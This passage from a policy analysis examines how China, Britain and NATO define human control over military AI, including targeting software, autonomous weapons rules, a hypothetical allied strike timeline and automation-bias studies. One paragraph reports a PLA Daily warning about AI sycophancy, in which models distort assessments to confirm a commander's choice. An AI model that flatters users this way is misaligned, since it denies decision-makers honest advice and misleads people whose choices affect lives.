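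Lim counted phrases by keyword and cautions that the numbers measure how the newspaper frames the issue. One of his qualifying phrases was "human-in-the-loop", which is as ambiguous in Chinese as in English. *大模型技术的军事应用综述* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a review of military uses for large AI models by researchers at the paramilitary police's engineering university, lists 人在回路 ("human in the loop") as a keyword beside 指挥控制 ("command and control"). "Final authority" can mean only a veto, because PLA Daily's writers, Lim notes, also describe commanders delegating bounded autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene.

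The disagreement was still visible in the summer of 2026. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, argued in the journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should produce optimal plans and AI should automate decision-making in real time. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a second article in the same journal with a different emphasis, though it does not draw the contrast itself. That article, from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, proposed better joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders to process information and develop their plans. Zhu's "automate" and the second article's "help" could describe the same software, or they could describe armies that give commanders quite different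 roles.

### The Party's reasons to trust and distrust machines

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, which has strong reasons to keep tight control over when the PLA fights. An autonomous boat that fired on a foreign patrol could start a crisis that nobody in Beijing had chosen. Yuan and colleagues' exception for politically sensitive cases therefore makes sense.

The PLA has long claimed that political indoctrination and willpower give it an advantage over its opponents. Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out that widespread automation could reduce the effect of both, since unmanned systems have no morale. This gives the PLA, which invests heavily in loyalty, some reason to keep loyal people near the centre of a battle.

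The same political system also makes machines attractive. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They conclude that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement. In one request, the PLA sought planning help for operational-level commanders, and in another, simultaneous control of more than 80 airborne assets over distances of more than 200 miles.

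A headquarters that doesn't trust its subordinates enough for mission command might prefer software that applies its rules consistently and has no career or faction to protect. American advocates of mosaic warfare want planning software to let junior officers act more freely when they lose contact, but the PLA could use much the same software to prevent this.

PLA authors rarely argue in public that AI should compensate for officers' professional shortcomings. None of the 52 articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey proposed this, and Lim found almost no support for it in a set of roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control. This lack of public support is weak evidence about what the leadership wants, because officers have an interest in defending one another, and editors of an official newspaper would be unlikely to welcome an essay calling the army's commanders untrustworthy.

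The writers' published arguments are almost entirely professional in tone. They defend the commander's role by appealing to the battlefield and to responsibility for war, and Lim found this language well over 20 times as often as appeals to Party control. He adds that readers can't infer the writers' purpose from this wording. Writers who defend a commander's authority against an algorithm may also be politely defending it against politicians.

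Lim connects the PLA's interest in AI to Xi's purges. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August only Xi and a discipline official remained on the commission, which normally has seven members. Lim reads the purges as a sign of distrust in human commanders, and thinks the investment in AI reflects a hope that machines can make up for them.

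The link is plausible, but it is an inference about motive. The United States, Israel and Ukraine also use decision-support software, though they have not just removed most of their high command, and the PLA would probably be buying it anyway. Lim makes a stronger case that a purge could make the software less reliable. Frightened officers exaggerate their units' readiness, and any system that relies on their reports will overstate it too.

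In the invented beach scenario, the software's picture of the enemy would be roughly right because it would come from satellites and radars. Its picture of the commander's own side could be badly wrong because units may send false reports to please their superiors. If a battalion had reported full ammunition and a successful exercise that never took place, the software would recommend it for a task it couldn't perform, with the same apparent precision as every other recommendation.

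PLA Daily has covered each half of this problem. Articles connecting AI to data quality rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and 数据造假 ("data fabrication") appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. Yet Lim found no article that linked fear of the purges to bad data for military AI. He doesn't claim to know whether the newspaper's writers haven't seen the connection or can't publish it.

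*China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that PLA Daily published a warning on 9 June 2026 about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are plainly wrong. The warning's author feared that models would distort assessments and ignore alternatives to confirm a choice the commander had already made. A commander could then keep full formal authority to decide but lose the honest advice needed to use it well, first from subordinates and then from the machine.

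### A software staff officer

In 2026 researchers at the National University of Defense Technology tested an AI system that does the work of a staff officer. The system combines large language models with live battlefield data. According to CW Pakistan, it sorts incoming reports, picks out what matters, and shows commanders the dangers and the gaps in their information. In a simulated beachhead battle, the researchers compared it with five military experts, who averaged 12 years of service and experience in amphibious warfare research.

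The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* relays the South China Morning Post's report that the AI made decisions 43% faster than the experienced commanders and was more than 90% accurate at identifying relevant information.

Those figures don't fully support the headline. Picking out relevant information is a staff task, and being good at it doesn't make a system a good commander. Neither number measures whether anyone's decision would have held the beach. "43% faster" is also ambiguous. A decision that used to take 10 minutes would take 5.7 if the time fell by 43%, or 7 if the rate of decisions rose by 43%. Five experts, however experienced, are too few to represent a profession.

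Still, the result is believable and probably useful. Language models are good at condensing many reports quickly, and the Air Force's DASH experiments found much larger gains in writing plans, a later step. As with the American targeting software, the benefit to human judgement depends on whether the headquarters gives the saved time to the commander or shortens its schedule.

The most interesting function identifies missing information. A commander's critical information requirements are the facts the commander must have before making a decision. Traditionally the commander plays a large part in choosing them, because they depend on what the commander is worried about. In *基于知识图谱的指挥员关键信息需求生成方法* (2022), Deng, Jiang and colleagues at the same university had already proposed generating these requirements automatically from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts and the links between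 them.

Software that does this well could catch a gap that a tired officer would miss. But it would shape the commander's questions as well as the answers. The mosaic commander in the previous section chose from a short list of plans, while this commander would work from a short list of things to check. If the software never flagged the state of the tide, a commander who relied on it might not think of the tide either.

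Chinese researchers have also built an AI that commands forces, but only in simulations. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes a virtual commander at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang that imitates the experience, personality and even the weaknesses of human leaders. The researchers keep it inside the laboratory, and Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. That ban is easy to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' proposal, because an air-defence computer that decides when to fire isn't leading the armed forces.

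### Why Chinese experts hesitate

Chinese specialists are less confident about military AI in expert journals than the grander newspaper essays suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles about military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. Because these specialists were writing mostly for other Chinese experts, Bresnick thinks they had little reason to mislead foreigners, though self-censorship may have softened their criticism.

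Chinese military writers' most distinctive worry is a lack of good data for training models. China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data. Exercises are less intense than battle, simulations are expensive, and enemy deception makes real battlefield data hard to label. Writers from a naval academy complained that the military still recorded some of its data on paper.

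Others worried that commanders wouldn't trust recommendations they couldn't explain, that people might lose control of AI systems, and that weak testing standards would allow unreliable systems into use. Several feared escalation or automation bias. Another concern was that jamming could cut networks and drone video could overload them.

Two of these obstacles have conflicting implications for command. If a model's recommendations can't be explained, a careful force would have a person examine each one. But that person may be unreachable where the network is likely to fail, so the force will want weapons that can act within preset limits. The PLA can't fully solve both problems by changing where the human sits in the sequence.

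Bresnick's evidence is several years old, and the complaint that AI can't reason beyond mathematical calculation no longer holds up well. The PLA is still short of combat data, because better AI models don't provide combat experience.

Some PLA authors expect such difficulties to disappear rather than be solved. According to Takagi, they cite London in the early twentieth century, when 300,000 horses left piles of manure in the streets. The manure stopped being a problem once cars replaced horses, and these authors think many problems of conventional warfare will become irrelevant in the same way. However, planners can't know in advance which problems will disappear. Intelligentized warfare would worsen the problem of a model mistaking a bus for a missile launcher.

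The PLA has kept buying AI despite these doubts. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues examined concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few concerned assessing damage. This fits the official description of AI as an assistant early in the kill chain. It doesn't prove that people control the later stages, since the public requests included no major weapons systems and the PLA would presumably keep its most sensitive work secret.

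Industry offers systems that extend further along the kill chain. Defense One (2025) describes an "Intelligent Precision Strike System" from the state arms maker Norinco, part of an effort to combine data from many units into "dynamic kill networks". According to the outlet, the system reflects a PLA ambition to field autonomous capabilities that blur the line between human oversight and machine execution. As with Western drones, the product itself doesn't determine whether an officer would approve each strike.

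### China's position at the United Nations

At the UN, China supports only limited arms control for autonomous weapons, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan note. In 2018 its delegation backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group on the subject, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones.

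The paper lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be terminated once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn and expand their own capabilities beyond what people expect. The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five. If so, the ban would cover almost nothing that a competent military would want, because commanders want weapons they can stop, aim and predict.

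Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. This comes closest to supervision with a veto, since a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

China's proposal leaves a gap between its two categories, and the imaginary drone from the discussion of American policy, which hunts missile launchers without a radio link, falls into it. The drone is lethal, selects its own targets and can't be recalled, but the ban doesn't cover it because it attacks only launchers and doesn't teach itself new tasks. It isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

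In a 2024 statement with the United States, China agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its position on conventional weapons is less clear. Chinese diplomats and military writers both insist on human control, but they define it loosely enough to include a machine that chooses its own target while a person keeps the power to stop it.

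## United Kingdom and NATO texts: human involvement that varies with context

British policy requires human involvement whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, but that involvement may end before launch. The Ministry of Defence calls its standard "context-appropriate human involvement", which, like the American "appropriate levels" of judgment, sets no fixed amount. Since introducing the standard in 2022, the ministry has mostly added procedures for who must record where in the process the human is involved and who must sign off. NATO's principles are shorter and vaguer, and each member also applies its own rules, which causes problems when several members contribute to one attack.

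### How the British wording developed

The UK Ministry of Defence first treated human involvement largely as a question of military efficiency. Its 2018 concept note *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18) argued that armed forces would gain their advantage by combining people and machines well. Its *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) then made human-machine teaming the default approach to AI and set a policy on weapons.

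The policy allows two ways to involve a person in the use of a weapon that picks its own targets: real-time supervision and "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters", which amounts to limits set in advance. It does not require a person to approve each strike. The ministry warns that always insisting on real-time supervision may needlessly restrict what a force can do. It gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than anyone could react.

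In a pledge that sounds much stricter, the same document says Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and doesn't intend to develop any. The pledge is nearly circular, though, because the passage describes the unacceptable weapon as one that attacks without context-appropriate human involvement. The imaginary drone from the discussion of American policy searches a 20-kilometre square for two hours and attacks any missile launcher it recognises. If the ministry decided that choosing the square, the time and the type of target was enough involvement, the drone would not be "fully autonomous" in the British sense, and Britain could build it without breaking the pledge.

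In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence issued a binding directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). The 2022 policy had asked for human involvement that was meaningful and suited to the context. Under the directive, involvement is the means by which people exercise "meaningful human control". This small change in wording is useful because an officer who sits at a console but can't affect what the weapon does is arguably involved, but has no control.

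JSP 936 is binding, with some qualifications. Staff have to do anything it marks "must", while "should" marks good practice. But the covering note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet. Teams that couldn't comply had to understand the risk and plan how they would comply. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the officials who oversee this work, presents the 2022 principles as a statement of intent and JSP 936 as the more detailed policy.

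### What the standard asks of designers, commanders and operators

Someone has to set out, for every agreed use of a system, where a person exercises the required involvement and who answers for the result. If the use changes, the ministry requires a fresh look at both. The rest of the work falls on different people at different times:

| Person | What British policy asks | What that could mean for the launcher-hunting drone |
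|---|---|---|
| Designer | Divide tasks between people and machine in every mode, and limit the system's behaviour by place, time or function | Make the drone stop searching after two hours, and test it against lorries that look like launchers |
| Commander, or whoever else holds the duty | Accept responsibility only if the available control matches the risk | Pick a square with little civilian traffic, and ask for a new assessment before using the drone near a town |
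| Operator | Know how the system behaves, where it fails and how far to trust it | Know that it confuses lorries with launchers in fog, and keep it on the ground when fog is forecast |

Designers bear the most responsibility, because commanders cannot easily add what designers leave out. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish for NATO's research organisation, also considers human involvement over a system's whole life. Both authors work at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, so the phrase "context appropriate human involvement" has passed from British policy into the alliance's research on human control. If involvement spans a system's whole life, an engineer who chooses the training data is exercising some of it. That is reasonable, but it also means a ministry could cite a great deal of human involvement in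 a weapon that nobody was watching when it fired.

JSP 936 accepts that explaining a machine-learning system's individual decisions may be impossible, and relies on testing to establish how well the system performs overall. Suppose tests show that targeting software identifies launchers correctly 97% of the time. That figure helps a commander decide whether to use the software at all, but it is much less useful to an officer asked to approve one particular strike, who can't tell from it whether the software has misidentified this target.

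The directive offers that officer some help. Where AI gives advice, designers should identify other sources of information and their origins, so that people can tell how strongly the AI is influencing the decision. A second sensor that works differently would be ideal. The directive uses only "should" here, but "must" would probably have been better for a system that approves strikes one at a time.

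Another provision suggests that software replacing an existing method might have to perform "globally at least" as well. A program that makes half as many mistakes as human analysts across a whole campaign could still make more of them near hospitals if its training data contained few hospitals. A reviewer would have to ask for results broken down by setting to notice, because the overall average would not show the difference.

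### Who decides what the context requires

Officials and officers inside the ministry decide. Each main defence organisation, such as one of the armed services, appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that projects get proper ethical scrutiny. Lawyers review every new weapon against international law. Project teams rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, and the rating determines who makes the decision. The gravest cases go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, a minister. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and lesser ones stay within the organisation running the project.

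This is more orderly than a general promise, but teams base the rating on the risk that would remain if their safeguards worked as intended. A team might rate the launcher-hunting drone as severe without safeguards and moderate with a timer and a map boundary. If the team is wrong about the boundary, it has also sent the decision to people too junior to make it. The UK Ministry of Defence partly guards against this by giving special attention to AI used in attacks, and by requiring staff to withdraw any system they find behaving outside acceptable bounds.

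Outsiders have had little say in UK policy. An ethics panel of academics, engineers and officials advised on the five principles in the 2022 policy, which cover people, responsibility, understanding, bias and reliability. Its members included Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. The panel's role was only advisory, and the UK Ministry of Defence states that the panel took no part in writing the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

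### The digital targeting web

Britain is developing targeting software faster than its policy on human involvement. The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" linking sensors, "deciders" and "effectors" (weapons or anything else that acts on a target). According to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by the London defence think tank RUSI, the government committed to a minimum version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. The people running the initiative want it to improve British fighting power by 2030.

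RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* describes the web as a broad idea for joining existing targeting systems together, so it will not be a single machine. The Army's contribution includes a targeting project called Asgard. Computer Weekly reports that several technology and consulting companies have contracts for it.

POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gives a hypothetical example. A Royal Navy ship detects enemy drones approaching a British base on an island and destroys some of them. The rest get through, and the ship's data passes automatically to a nearby headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat. If the surviving drones were 15 km from the base and flying at 50 metres a second, the headquarters would have five minutes, enough for a person to check the threat properly. If they were missiles flying at 1,000 metres a second, it would have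 15 seconds, and waiting for headquarters to confirm the threat would be hard to justify.

The UK Ministry of Defence's brief to industry, *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), is less clear about who decides. It tells companies to "assume automation; prove trust" and asks for software that finds targets by itself, presents them to users and keeps records nobody can alter. It also requires people to stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this makes the machine the decision-maker and the person its assistant. The wording is almost certainly a slip, because in the scenario printed beneath it, human operators validate the software's results and check them against the rules of engagement, and other passages have people authorising courses of action. A company reading the whole document would understand that the ministry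 wants people to decide. But this is the only line in the list of requirements that defines the human role, and a contractor could build a system that follows it literally.

Practitioners disagree about whether the web changes much. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (August 2026) argues that rapid targeting needs changes in how commanders delegate authority as well as better technology. UK Defence Journal quotes from the same study a senior policymaker who saw "nothing fundamentally different" in modern targeting policy. That is plausible as a description of policy, but if the web brings an approving officer ten times as many targets, the officer's work will change a great deal even under the same rule. The study also warns that measuring success by the number of targets struck in a given time could squeeze out the human judgement needed to win a war.

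### Acting first with a human in the loop

The ministry's 2025 concept note on command and control, JCCN 1/25, makes recommendations that are hard to combine. It calls for AI tools that help people make sense of information "at machine speeds" and for AI that supports "human-in-the-loop decision-making". It also advises decision-makers in chaotic situations to act first and study the result afterwards, because there is little point in deliberating.

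A proposed framework called ADAPT (assess, diagnose, approach, project and tune) combines these ideas. Staff assess by gathering data and analysing it with the help of software. They diagnose what sort of situation they face and how closely they need to work with partners, then choose an approach on that basis. They "project" by carrying out the chosen activities, and the UK Ministry of Defence places the human in the loop at this stage. They tune by watching the effects and repeating the cycle.

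The approach depends on which of four kinds of situation the staff think they are in. The categories come from Cynefin, a decision-making framework devised by the management theorist Dave Snowden. The right-hand column below applies them to the island base:

| Situation | Recommended order | At the island base |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Sense, categorise, respond | Familiar drones fly straight in, and the crew follows its drill |
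| Complicated | Sense, analyse, respond | Unfamiliar drones circle offshore, and analysts work out what they are for |
| Complex | Probe, sense, respond | Jamming turns some drones back but not others, so the crew tries other frequencies |
| Chaotic | Act, sense, respond | The radar is down and the base is on fire, so the crew shoots at the nearest threat |

Acting first doesn't strictly contradict keeping a human in the loop, because the one who acts first can be human. This seems to be the intended reading of the concept note, which describes responses in chaos as instinctive and states that a person must keep overall control and accountability. But an officer firing on instinct is in the loop only as the one who presses the button. The 2022 policy would also allow the commander to settle in advance what the base's guns may shoot at, and the guns to then act first. The concept note doesn't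 specify which arrangement should apply.

A harder problem is that the framework requires staff to diagnose the situation before they pick an approach, and in chaos they have no time to do so. Software would probably suggest the label, and an officer who saw "chaotic" on the screen would have official encouragement to stop deliberating. A wrong label could therefore lead the officer to act without thinking when there was time to think. For example, the fires at the base might be the work of one saboteur, and the "nearest threat" might be a rescue helicopter.

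The advice for complex situations also fits targeting badly. The ministry thinks commanders facing great uncertainty shouldn't try to be confident in their first moves, and should prefer probes that are "safe to fail". A burst of jamming can be such a probe, but a missile can't, because the law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target before striking. But the note covers command in general, including work with charities and other government departments, and it lists targeting among the subjects that need further study.

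### Authority nearest the action

JCCN 1/25 also proposes giving decision-making authority to people close to an operation, because they will probably understand it best. They could also use forces from other services. A company commander ashore, for example, might direct a ship's missile or a drone flown by the Air Force. The proposal extends mission command and would save the time spent asking a headquarters for permission.

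The presumption is sensible when the person on the spot can see something that others can't. The digital targeting web is meant to make that less common. Suppose a drone films a launcher, an analyst 300 km away studies the video, and a rocket crew waits 60 km from the target with no view of it. The crew is closer to the target but knows less about it than the analyst, who may not know that a friendly patrol has just moved into the next village. It would be better to choose who approves the strike by who has both a current picture of the target and enough time to examine it than by who is "nearest the action".

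The ministry sees the danger of leaving this vague. It wants every commander to understand who holds which authority at all times, partly for legal reasons and partly because uncertainty wastes time. It also wants to stop sending ever more information and decisions to one overloaded commander. One of its more promising ideas is software that records the reasoning behind decisions and flags inconsistencies as staff talk. Such a record might show that two officers each thought the other had checked the village.

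### NATO's principles of responsible use

NATO has to make its wording acceptable to every member. Its 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept all six. Two of them directly concern the human's place in the decision loop.

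The principle of accountability calls for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility for the result. Like a promise of human command, it makes a person answerable for an attack but does not specify when that person must act.

Governability comes closer to a design requirement. People should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend. The principle doesn't clearly require a person to do the switching off, though it seems at first to favour supervision with a veto. Nobody could switch off the launcher-hunting drone in flight, because it has no radio link. Designers could argue that the drone still meets the requirement if it ends its own search when it leaves the square, but that wouldn't help if it stayed inside the square and attacked fuel lorries.

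NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been working on a certification standard to make the principles easier to apply, and the UK Ministry of Defence supports this work. Professionals in the alliance are still debating where humans need to intervene. *Human Oversight in AI-driven defence* (2025), from C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, asks "at what positions do we need the human interventions".

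### What joint doctrine adds

Allied joint doctrine covers who approves an attack in more detail, though it was written with people in mind. The 2021 targeting publication introduced a definition of "target engagement authority", the power to approve an attack on a given target. Earlier sections described how a commander assigns that power according to the type of target. Software can therefore nominate a target under NATO doctrine, but somebody has to hold the authority to engage it.

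The same edition leaves much to national governments. NATO removed references to "vetting" because it considers this check on targets a national responsibility. It also removed the term "red card holder", meaning an officer who can refuse to let a nation's forces take part in a particular strike. Nations can still refuse, because the doctrine subjects every operation to the laws of the host country and of each country that sends troops.

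The reservations printed at the front show that members disagree about which targets are lawful as well as about terminology. NATO's text includes a presumption that, in cases of doubt, a normally civilian object isn't contributing to military action. The United States recorded that it recognised no such legal presumption. The gap narrowed in 2023, when the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Germany called the passage on facilities with both civilian and military uses legally incorrect. Belgium wanted the doctrine to make clear that the law of armed conflict still applies in self-defence, which matters because the fastest automated weapons are usually defensive.

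NATO has been drafting a Cross-Domain Command Concept that might bring some of this together. The UK Ministry of Defence aligned its own concept note with the draft's main themes, which are dynamic command, collective understanding, technological adaptation and resilience. The latest draft then dated from May 2025. The UK note is therefore a non-binding proposal based partly on an unfinished one, and an officer cannot currently use either document to decide whether to let a machine fire.

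### One strike, three countries

Suppose NATO is defending its eastern border. A German drone films a truck-mounted rocket launcher backing into a barn. British software receives the video and nominates the launcher as a target. The best weapon within reach is an American rocket battery. The launcher will leave in exactly 15 minutes. The times below are invented:

| Step | Who does it | Time | What could go wrong |
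|---|---|---|---|
| Release the video to allies | German staff | 3 min | Allies get the coordinates but not the video |
| Identify and rank the target | British software | 10 sec | A label such as "launcher, 92%" hides the reason for the doubt |
| Check the identification | British analyst | 2 min | The analyst doesn't know what the drone crew saw earlier |
| Approve the attack | Officer with NATO's engagement authority | 3 min | The officer assumes the analyst ruled out civilians |
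| Check American rules and accept the mission | American staff | 4 min | They assume NATO's approval settled the facts |
| Prepare the rocket and fly it to the target | American crew | 3 min | Nobody can recall it |

The total is 15 minutes and 10 seconds, so the rocket hits an empty barn. Even if the British program worked instantly, the rocket would arrive just as the launcher pulled out. In an alliance, handovers between countries can easily take longer than the computing. A standing agreement to release this kind of video would save up to three minutes, and American staff could save more by starting their check while the NATO officer was still considering the target.

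The attack needs two approvals. The NATO officer decides whether the alliance wants it, and the American chain of command decides whether American forces will carry it out. This is slow, but it gives a second group a chance to object. They can use that chance only if they receive the evidence along with the target. If they receive only coordinates and a percentage, they can check whether their rules allow attacks on launchers but not whether a launcher is there.

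All three countries could follow their own rules without anyone asking whether the British program is reliable enough to direct an American rocket at a barn. Germany supplied the video and has no reason to test a British program. Britain has assessed the program under JSP 936, but only for the uses British officials agreed to. American Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover targeting software or require senior review of a rocket whose target a person chose.

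British rules are stricter about AI that Britain receives than about AI it shares. If Britain fired a rocket using an ally's AI, the UK Ministry of Defence would require its responsible officer to be satisfied that the ally's system met British policy. When Britain shares its own AI, that officer only "should" check, as far as possible, how the partner will use it. The difference is understandable, since Britain controls its own weapons but not its allies'. But if every country took this approach, each would check the AI it received more carefully than the AI it supplied, and received AI is harder to check when the supplier's data are secret.

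The UK Ministry of Defence wants the digital targeting web to make transfers of British targeting data to allied weapons routine. One requirement in its brief to industry is to pass the data "direct to allied effector based on prioritisation", with no mention of a person who makes the decision. NATO's approval rules would still apply, and another requirement in the same document does place a person between sensor and weapon. But engineers will have to design the connection deliberately to include that person, because a direct link is simpler and faster.

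Allies could avoid some of the delay by writing their restrictions into software, so that it never offered a German crew a target that German law would rule out. The British brief already calls for "policy-as-code", which could do this for simple rules about places and target types. It would work much less well for deciding whether the expected harm to the farmer's family is excessive compared with the value of one launcher. That judgement depends on facts about this barn, and countries that agree on the rule can still disagree about the answer.

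In March 2025, NATO also bought a common tool, Maven Smart System NATO, from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. It is NATO's version of the American targeting software described earlier. The purchase took about six months from stating the requirement to signing the contract, which is very quick for the alliance. If German, British and American staff could all open the same video in the system, the second group of approvers would have something to examine. But buying the software doesn't oblige Germany to share the video, and it doesn't change who has the authority to approve the attack.

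### Is the wording too elastic?

Critics of the British position complain that "context-appropriate" is vague enough to cover whatever the Ministry of Defence wants to buy. They don't usually demand that a person be directly involved in every shot. But officers can't follow a standard without some idea of what would fail it. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records that in September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would explain the phrase so that officers had guidance on which weapons and practices were acceptable.

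Article 36, which popularised the term "meaningful human control", has tried to supply the missing criteria. It argues that the technology must be predictable and reliable, that users must have accurate information about the weapon and the place where it will operate, that a person must be able to exercise judgement in time to affect the outcome, and that somebody must be accountable. These tests don't specify numbers either, but a reviewer could use them to reject a weapon or a particular use of it. The launcher-hunting drone might meet these tests over an empty training area but fail them over farmland, where the commander couldn't know who would drive through during the two hours.

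A House of Lords committee reached a similar view in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. It supported the government's aim of being ambitious, safe and responsible but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control throughout a system's life. The government declined to adopt a definition, arguing that existing law already prohibits the outcomes the committee feared. According to Computer Weekly's summary of the reply, ministers considered caution already built into their whole approach.

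The government's best argument, which American officials also make, is that no fixed amount of human involvement would suit every weapon. The 2022 policy adds that definitions based on technology can become outdated or encourage people to get round them. JSP 936 also addresses part of the complaint by requiring teams to record where humans are involved and a named person to accept responsibility.

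That answer is about process, but the critics mainly asked about limits. The ministry maintains in JSP 936 that it can't list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does. The point is fair, since the same drone can be acceptable with one set of limits and reckless with another, but the ministry could publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable systems that include their limits. It has already given its staff a collection of good-practice case studies. Officers and Parliament would learn far more about what "context-appropriate" means from declassified versions of these, with one or two rejected proposals added, than from another definition.

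The criticism has continued as the plans have grown. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, note that the new government has increased its commitment to military AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, links worries about human control to the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. The ministry's method depends on judging each case and learning from the results, and it can't learn whether a commander had enough control over a strike if nobody records the civilians the strike killed.

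## Approving each strike under time pressure

Politicians defending military AI usually describe a design in which an officer approves each strike. This design is also the easiest to verify on paper, since one only has to check whether an officer approved the strike, but it is much harder to tell whether that officer could realistically have refused.

### What a real approval requires

Approval protects people only if the officer would probably refuse a bad target. To do that, the officer needs independent information, time to use it, and the authority to refuse without penalty. A force can keep the approval step even when the officer lacks one of these.

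| Condition | What the officer needs | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Evidence that doesn't come from the software or the database behind it | The screen shows a recommendation beside a summary of the same data, and they look like two sources |
| Time | Long enough to examine the evidence and get an answer to a question | The list of targets grows and the staff doesn't |
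| Authority to refuse | The power to stop a strike because of doubt, not only because it breaks a rule | A senior officer has already approved the list, so the approver only confirms that the file is complete |
| No penalty | A career that survives refusing a target that turns out to be real | Commanders count strikes and ask only the people who refuse to explain themselves |

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer in this position. At 2:47 a.m., an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice. An allied intelligence cell has studied the target's movements for 16 hours, but the commander has never met anyone in the cell.

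The commander has full legal authority to refuse a strike but almost no independent information. The ally provides the score, the target and the surveillance, and its intelligence staff answer any questions the commander radios in. The article ends by reminding officers that they can refuse, which suggests a concern that some of them forget this.

The article is one practitioner's view, not Australian doctrine, but it makes some practical proposals. One is for the legal officer to ask whether evidence "independent of the AI" shows that the target is lawful. Another would require a second person to authorise the riskier strikes, which would help much more if that person had different evidence than if both were reading the same screen.

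The condition about penalties matters because even an excellent reviewer refuses many valid targets. In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 60 are wrong. One reviewer has independent evidence, catches 80% of the errors and refuses 5% of the valid targets. Another sees only the software's own data, catches 10% of the errors and refuses 1% of the valid targets.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets refused | Wrong targets struck | Valid targets refused |
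|---|---|---|---|
| Has independent evidence | 48 | 12 | 47 |
| Sees only the software's data | 6 | 54 | 9 |

The better reviewer prevents 42 more mistaken strikes but also loses 38 more valid targets. A commander learns about a lost target quickly if the launcher fires that night, but may never learn about a mistaken strike unless somebody investigates. The commander could therefore easily conclude that the worse reviewer was better.

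### Experiments on automation bias

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, studied this kind of deference with Lauren Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Respondents could change their first answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

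Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to a targeting tool could make them more deferential than no training would. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn measured people's existing knowledge rather than varying it, and their respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake.

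*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), an older laboratory study, gives a better idea of how large the effect can be. Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, about 65% followed it, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

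The students had independent information and often didn't use it. An approver may likewise have a live video feed on a second screen and never look at it, especially if the software has been right all night.

Deferring to software makes sense when the software is better than the person. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Maven is presumably much better now, but an approver can't allow for a weakness like poor accuracy in snow without knowing about it.

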